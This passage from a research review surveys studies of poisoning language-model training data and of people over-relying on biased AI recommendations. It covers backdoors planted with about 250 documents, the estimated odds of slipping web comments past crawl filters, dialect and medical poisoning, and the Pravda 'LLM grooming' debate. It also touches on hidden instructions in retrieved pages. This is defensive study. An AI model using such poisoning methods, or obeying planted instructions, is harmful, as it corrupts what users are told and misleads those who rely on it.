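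This is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, at least for simple behaviours and within the range tested. Producing gibberish on a cue is easy to learn and does limited harm, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The largest dataset was less than a tenth the size of the three-trillion-token collection used for an earlier OLMo model. Above all, Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but had not planted them during pre-training.

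### Planted comments

A poisoned document also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would do so. They worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove spam, foreign-language text and poor writing. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the three:

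0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If about 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The true number of pages is probably higher, because they counted every page with comments as open to attack and could not see which sites block or delete spam. The comparison with the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments is also loose, since those documents were many times longer than the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words. Automated advertisements did not work at all as another route into the training data, because the crawlers that supply it do not capture the adverts' contents.

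To test how such comments would affect a model, the researchers trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text praised one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. It contained no cue, so the preference could affect any question about the two companies. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the planted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so slightly more than half the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in models of every size.

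The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. The two largest models kept less of the shift than the smallest at every dose of poison. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the two lower doses, the smallest kept about 60% and the two largest between 14% and 21%.

These results appear to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that size gave no protection. But the figures from Graf and colleagues can also be arranged by the number of planted tokens, since each model read about 40 tokens per parameter:

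| Model's parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift after pre-training | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

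A model with 11 times as many parameters and 11 times as much training text shifted about as far when the number of planted tokens was the same. The comment experiment therefore supports the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The difference between the sizes appeared only during the later training, which the pre-training experiments with gibberish did not include.

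Whether later training removes a planted behaviour may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning examples don't contain a backdoor's secret cue, so they do little to directly change how a model responds to it. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning does change. This would explain why later training could remove a preference from a large model and leave a backdoor in place, but neither team planted both in the same model. The remaining shifts are also small, and each company comparison had only 20 test items, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. When the planted text lacked question-and-answer labels, as most real comments do, the largest model showed no shift towards the planted company after fine-tuning.

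### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data to poisoned data can, in some conditions, strengthen the poison's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits from another model's unrelated output if both started with the same weights. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German but never used German with anyone else. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German.

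The effect also occurs without hidden traces from another model. In a separate test, the poisoned data were 600 answers giving obsolete names of American birds, again for Michael. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised the share of unrelated answers to Michael that sounded 19th-century from 8.1% to 71.9%. Similarly, in a small network that reads handwritten digits, clean examples raised the rate at which a planted white patch caused misreadings of new kinds of digit from 9.8% to 60.5%.

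The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name "Michael" and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German, and training tends to credit the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that a model picks up is

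L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to credit the task and the name, respectively, and c is much larger. The illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is 3%. It rises to 63% with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 76% with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

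Unrelated data mostly failed to produce the effect in the experiments. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, and the result for a more worrying trait was weaker. They trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Adding honest examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given that instruction. Dilution worked as expected in other studies they cite. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) nearly stopped a trait from passing between models by drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased source.

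None of this contradicts the experiments with 250 documents. In those, ordinary web text surrounded the poison from the start, so the models could always compare it with plenty of text that lacked the cue. That may be why adding more clean text made so little difference.

### Poison aimed at a dialect and at medicine

Backdoors usually rely on an unusual cue, but a way of speaking can serve as one. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two Llama models on ordinary questions and answers mixed with questions in African American English that received stereotyped replies. They then asked the same things in African American and Standard American English, and a classifier scored the answers for toxicity. These are some of the scores, with African American English first in each pair:

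| Planted examples | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 and 0.3 | 5.3 and 0.8 |
| 200, with about 4,000 clean ones | 23.8 and 11.5 | 35.1 and 4.5 |
| 50, with 15,000 clean ones | 1.0 and 0.6 | 16.6 and 0.4 |
| 200, with 15,000 clean ones | 66.1 and 7.4 | 2.4 and 1.8 |

At the highest dose, toxicity rose much more for African American English than for Standard American English. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that even minimal poisoning has an effect and that larger models are more vulnerable, but their figures don't support either claim well. In four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model, the score for African American English was lower than in the unpoisoned version. Fifty planted examples apparently did more harm than 200 in the same amount of clean data. Abbas and colleagues give no margins of error, and such jumps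 in the scores suggest that chance plays a large part.

Because the planted examples tied the dialect to stereotypes, a higher score mainly shows that the models learned what the data contained. However, when the researchers tried to provoke racist answers, the poisoned models also used slurs that appeared nowhere in the planted text, while the clean models refused. The poisoned data may have weakened the models' safeguards and allowed them to reproduce patterns from pre-training. But fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so the stereotypes may not be the only cause.

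Medical misinformation in training data can cause harm without a cue in the prompt, because patients and doctors ask about the affected subjects anyway. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The increase is modest, but only one token in 100,000 was replaced, and those tokens could make up a large part of the training text about one treatment. The unchanged test scores are more worrying, because a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have no warning.

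### Damage to overall quality

Poison can also make a model worse in general, as careless or random contamination might. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how this damage grows with the poisoned share of the data, ε. They define the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

with both perplexities measured on clean text. In their training runs, Δ was roughly C·ε^a, where a was not a whole number.

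The fractional power is surprising because the simplest theory predicts a = 2. In that theory, the clean model's weights sit at the bottom of a smooth bowl whose height is the error. A share ε of poison pulls the weights away by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of the bowl, height increases with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.1% should then cut the damage a hundredfold.

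Halder and colleagues show that the prediction can fail when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the influence of any one example to a ceiling τ. A low ceiling wastes information from the rare examples, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high ceiling gives the poison more influence, about ε·τ^γ. The exponents β and γ describe how fast each error changes with the ceiling, and the best compromise makes the two errors equal:

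τ^(−β) = ε·τ^γ, so τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Each error is then ε^(β/(β + γ)). The damage depends on its square, so

Δ ∝ ε^(2β/(β + γ))

If β and γ are equal, the power is 1, and a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage only tenfold. In a simplified regression model with an exact solution, the power also depends on the amount of data. For one moderately extreme kind of data, the power is 1 when data are abundant, but 0.5 when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. With a power of 0.5, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage only about threefold.

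If language models behave this way, removing most of the bad text from a dataset would help less than the smooth theory suggests. Halder and colleagues only hypothesize the link to language models, and the exponents they measured changed with model size and training time. The theory can't predict how many documents a backdoor needs, because a successful backdoor leaves a model's performance on clean text almost unchanged.

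### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots in practice involves a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the making of a multilingual model, puts the network at more than 190 sites and reports that a French government agency exposed it in February 2024. The sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic that became known as "LLM grooming".

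A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The report also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by spreading such narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim is evidence of what he intended, but it doesn't establish that he succeeded.

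Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's result. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed.

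The citations appeared only in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and not in answers to general ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds only unreliable ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers of every kind.

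The second step of that argument is weak because successful grooming would also produce a concentration on narrow questions. Planted text should work best where nothing contradicts it, whether it reaches the model through training or a search. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates everything it can find instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. That is some evidence against a plan to exploit data voids, but a reader who gets a false answer is no better off if the network filled the void by accident.

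Their figures also show that citing Pravda sites and giving false answers are partly separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its responses, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to those sites. Gemini's errors could have come from training, pages it read but did not cite, or guessing.

### What later measurements counted

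Newer tests give very different figures. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how the think tank Demos tested five models on claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream media had not covered them. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI search assistants.

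| Test | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demos, in InternetUA | Supported or reinforced the organisation's claims | about 17% |
| GDI | Repeated contested or false claims | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The choice of questions explains much of the spread. GDI's 70% applies only to questions about data voids, which few users may ask. If one question in 1,000 were about a data void, the rate would amount to 0.07% of all answers. The Latvian figures count citations, and an answer can cite a hostile source to reject it. In the Demos test, 52% of answers rebutted the false claim outright, while another 31% used the organisation's narratives without attribution.

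*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reported on a larger, automated test in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies exaggerated the problem mainly because they relied on small sets of questions. That criticism fits NewsGuard's test better than the Latvian one, which was large and still found a wide gap between languages. The average rate of propaganda across many questions can be low even when people who ask in Russian, or about neglected subjects, get much worse answers.

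### Training or live search

These field tests mostly involve chatbots that search the web, so they are better evidence about poisoned context than about poisoned training data. A citation shows that the chatbot found the page when it was asked the question. In Latvia, hostile sources did not become more common as the election approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the chatbots retrieve sources. A developer could separate the two causes by asking the same model the same questions with search switched off. If the false answers remained, training would be the more likely source.

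A page with false information can influence an answer as soon as a search tool finds it, without passing any training filters, but it stops doing so once the tool excludes it. A false claim in a model's weights stays there until further training removes it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for doctors, says that for systems that retrieve documents, attacks at the time of use are often more pressing than poisoned training data. It especially warns about pages or clinical notes with hidden instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from its user.

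None of the field tests shows that Pravda articles have changed a model's weights, but the articles could plausibly do so through Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources. The comment experiment suggests that lasting influence this way is unlikely for well-covered subjects in large models, but doesn't rule it out for obscure subjects.

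### Defences and their limits

Developers can exclude sources they distrust. The team behind TildeOpen left out websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and removed Russian-language text on certain subjects. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda this way. Measuring the benefit would require a second model trained on the unfiltered data. Excluding sites also doesn't remove claims that someone has copied to Wikipedia or posted as a comment on a respectable page. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the rest of a page, or comparing saved copies of the page to spot text that appeared later, but tested neither idea.

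In the comment study, filters that judge the text itself rejected about 94% of the planted comments that reached them, but they also rejected about 93% of ordinary comments. They were screening out weak pages, not detecting poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish, which suggests that it would also stop the simplest backdoors in the 250-document experiments. But about two-thirds of the planted false beliefs survived, because a faithful rewrite preserves false claims that seem plausible.

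*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and too expensive. Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone can also give false reassurance, because the batches in experiments by Clarke and colleagues were nearly harmless until they were mixed with clean data.

Another option is to check a model's answers instead of what it has learned. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, but about one in five of its alarms was false. It works only in fields that have an up-to-date database of this kind. For live search, GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Alyukov and colleagues suggest warnings on searches that return little reliable material,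 as well as more journalism on neglected subjects, which is the only one of these measures that would add accurate material for chatbots to find.

Further training on clean data has the most experimental support, but its results are the least predictable. It removed most of the planted company preferences from the larger models, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived it. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't tell from an early drop how much more training it will take to remove a backdoor.

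## Experiments on people who receive recommendations

A biased or false answer harms a job applicant or a patient only if someone acts on it. Many organisations therefore have a person review an AI's recommendations, but the review can fail in two ways. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that the reviewer should have rejected, based on the evidence or their own judgement. "Algorithmic aversion" means rejecting advice that would have helped, out of distrust of algorithms. One person can do both. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad follows it 70% of the time. The reviewer will accept 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and reject 24 of the 80 right ones.

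### Choosing applicants with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and had them screen applicants for 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had work histories of similar quality; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student or heritage groups signalled race.

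Each participant did one round without AI, then three with scripted recommendations. These were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the preferences of three real embedding models, which favoured White candidates for both kinds of job, or reversed those preferences. The severely biased ones included both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

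Wilson and colleagues dropped rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. In every remaining round, people therefore chose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how often people chose two White candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, badly paid jobs | People, badly paid jobs |
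|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices never differed significantly from the AI's. The 90% figure under severe bias needs careful interpretation, because even a participant who followed the AI completely had to pick one candidate from the group it rejected. In that condition, a White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for an equally qualified candidate from another group.

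The evidence that people pushed back against the AI at all is weak. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes Wilson as saying that people went along with the AI unless its bias was obvious, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that participants pushed back only against extreme bias. But when an AI always favours one group, people can depart from its advice in only one direction, so carelessness alone makes them look more moderate than the AI. Someone who followed the AI in 81% of rounds and chose at random in the others would produce the 90% in the table. Under moderate bias the same person would score 69%, following the AI less closely than the participants Wilson and colleagues measured, who scored 75%.

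The design also made it easy to justify following the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The unfairness appears only across many choices, and each participant made four. The experiment is strong evidence that a reviewer can pass on a bias without noticing it, but it doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to.

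Doubting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by about 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by about 49 points when it ran against them. They may have recognised only the familiar prejudice, although these results come from an exploratory analysis of participants' own ratings.

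Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an Implicit Association Test, which some employers use in training, changed people's choices. Participants took a version on race and status either before or after screening candidates. Taking it first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by about 13%. The interaction between task order and type of job was statistically significant, but none of the direct comparisons was. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. The result justifies running a larger trial before employers spend money on the training.

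### From people to a model and back

Wilson and colleagues did not test whether a bias persisted after the biased recommendations stopped, so their experiment can't establish that people adopt a model's biases as their own, although Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. Glickman and Sharot (2024) provide better evidence in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They tracked a bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people.

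First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image network trained on their 5,000 answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable as well as biased. When Glickman and Sharot gave it almost entirely correct labels, 53% of them "sad", its output stayed at 53%. When they gave it random labels, again 53% "sad", it answered "sad" every time, for the same reason that a model might label every cook a woman.

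A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The important measure is their first answer, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces. Before working with the network, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, the average rose to 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks, which shows that they had learned to classify new faces more like the network did.

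To test whether people would have the same influence, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants, who had learned from the first group's answers and said "sad" 54.8% of the time. In two further versions, they misled participants about where the answers came from. Each version had 50 participants.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | First answers of "sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
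|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | A person | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | no significant rise | 11.3% |

Participants who thought they were disagreeing with an AI changed their answer about a third of the time, whether the other answer really came from an AI or a person. The lasting change in their own judgement depended on both the label and how biased the answers were, and was largest when strongly biased answers were labelled as coming from an AI. This helps to explain why people had less influence, though a group of people as biased as the network might also have shifted others' judgements.

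The experiment covers one pass through the loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the last group's answers. That group's answers moved towards the first network's but not past them. The network therefore exaggerated the pattern, and people adopted part of the exaggeration. A second network would probably exaggerate again if its training answers were equally noisy.

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, another was always correct, and a third made large random errors. After people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates rose by about 2 points on average. After they worked with the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations,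 but grew in follow-up experiments in which people used a single algorithm for longer. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated pictures, then chose again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Each picture appeared for only 1.5 seconds, much like an image in a social media feed. The second round of choices followed soon afterwards, so Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the change lasts.

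### Errors that outlast the assistance

An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), tested what happens when the AI is switched off. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether most cells were dark or light. The AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which people could classify correctly without help. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, unassisted participants misjudged an average of 0.7 of the ten 40/60 samples, while assisted participants misjudged 2.2.

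Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people from Prolific, added a second phase. These are the error rates on the critical samples:

| Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone (second experiment) | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout (second experiment) | 6% | 5% |
| With AI, then alone (third experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI (third experiment) | 7% | 37% |

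People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. They also tended to carry its error over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. As the last row shows, people who had already done the task well by themselves copied the AI as much as beginners did, which is just as worrying for employers.

In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so ignorance of the errors doesn't explain the copying. Individual results varied widely, so the averages probably combine people who copied nearly every error with others who copied hardly any. The unassisted phase came only minutes after the assisted one, and it's unclear whether the habit would last overnight or persist after a correction from a colleague.

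### Warnings and incentives

In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the effect and tested a simple remedy. They told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The three groups misjudged 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples, respectively, while the AI was on. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of that phase, so the advantage of saying "wrong" instead of "correct" remains uncertain.

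A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. Among 198 people from Prolific, it cut the error rate from about 30% to 17% while they had the AI's help, and from about 28% to 14% after that help was removed. The warning did not make people reject good advice on the other samples, though most of those were easy. In a third experiment, with 243 people, those who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

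Knowing how often an AI fails is less useful than knowing where it fails. The students who received no accuracy figure made the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%), yet they copied its errors most. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's reasoning, which could help people judge particular cases, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

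People also catch some types of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A reviewer who finds most slips may therefore still miss most of the conceptual mistakes, for which an organisation most needs a second opinion.

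Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one of the AI's as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others and accepted more of the AI's errors, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. This small advantage disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

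Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start had a clear effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, this is only a correlation, and making enthusiasts more sceptical might not make them more accurate. All the participants saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without them.

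### When people use good advice too little

Workers may have a reason to ignore an AI even when they trust it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork categorised images with help from an AI. Almog offered some of them a second job at double the pay, based on ratings from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, except in a randomly chosen control group, how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI's.

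Workers who knew that their use of AI was visible changed their answers to match the AI's recommendation in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they didn't become more selective about which recommendations to accept.

The loss is modest, but it occurred even though Almog had told workers that the specialist would judge them on their expected accuracy in the same task with the same kind of help. The effect persisted when workers were told that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform. Their choice of public feedback suggests that they worried about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. More than twice as many wanted the feedback to emphasise that confidence when it would also reveal how much they had used the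 AI.

Their fear was justified, at least among fellow workers. Almog later rehired some of the freelancers and had them rate one another, with a financial reason to care only about accuracy. They still marked colleagues down for using the AI, and accepting three more recommendations lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did. So an employer that records how often staff accept AI advice, perhaps to detect over-reliance, could push them to reject good advice.

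### Better AI and less attentive recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varies the quality of the AI, which the studies so far held fixed. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the study used data from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The true scores were known, so Dell'Acqua could tell good decisions from bad ones, which is impossible when all the candidates are equally qualified.

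Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, according to Big Think. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert, improved with practice and made better decisions. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, this happens because people gain less from checking an AI's work when the AI is usually right.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80% of cases and an alert recruiter corrects half of its mistakes, so together they are right in 90%. If a better AI is right in 88% of cases but the recruiter stops checking, the result is only 88%. An AI that was right in 95% of cases would do better than either, even with nobody checking. Inattention does harm mainly when an AI is accurate enough that people trust it but still makes mistakes they could have caught. It also does harm when the mistakes fall mostly on one group, because a high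 average accuracy can hide them.

### From online tasks to professional work

Apart from Dell'Acqua's recruiters, most of these participants were students or online workers doing short tasks for small payments, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to the effects in hospitals or personnel departments. Professionals know more about the subject and have to answer for their decisions, but they may also use the same system for months, often under time pressure. Wilson and colleagues' experiment took about 25 minutes.

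Expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts' and non-experts' responses to mental health emergencies, although people without the advice made unbiased decisions. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to a model's predictions unintentionally changed how a group of clinicians made decisions. Research cited in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) found that experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could still default to accepting its recommendations when these were inconsistent.

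Studies of real workplaces often find that professionals follow algorithmic advice less than they should. Almog cites examples from hiring, radiology and pretrial courts. These findings are compatible with the experiments on over-reliance. Researchers who give people deliberately wrong advice can detect only excessive trust, while those who study a generally accurate system will mostly find good advice that people ignored. A radiologist could make both mistakes, overruling a correct warning about a familiar kind of scan and accepting a wrong one about an unfamiliar kind.

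### Keeping a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute note that current laws don't define adequate supervision. In hiring, a survey cited by Wilson and colleagues found that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Their own experiment suggests that choosing fair-minded reviewers isn't enough to prevent biased decisions. Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI, but when they received biased recommendations, their decisions reflected most of that bias.

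Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer should reduce direct copying, but it may not keep their judgement independent for long. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first but still became more biased from one block to the next. Unassisted practice did not protect Vicente and Matute's participants either. Human involvement can still help in some settings. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026), Danish recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than an AI's.

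A reviewer also sees too few cases to recognise a moderate bias. If an AI favours White candidates for 74% of vacancies, a manager filling four posts will typically see it favour them for three. But an unbiased AI would, by chance, favour them for at least three of four posts 31% of the time. Over 100 vacancies, an unbiased AI would almost never favour them for 74 or more. The organisation can therefore detect the bias by pooling its managers' records, even if no manager could detect it on their own.

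Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI is a poor test of supervision, since the workers in Almog's experiment overruled it more often and became less accurate. An organisation would learn more by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with ones it knows to be right, as experimenters do, and measuring how well reviewers tell them apart. The planted errors would have to include conceptual mistakes and biases against particular groups, because a reviewer who catches every typing error may still miss those.

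## Records of hiring systems in use

Online experiments can show that people follow biased recommendations, but not what happens to real job applicants. Hiring software records each applicant's score and sometimes what the recruiter did next. Companies seldom share these records, but two studies from 2026 cover millions of applications and tens of thousands of vacancies.

### How many employers use AI to hire

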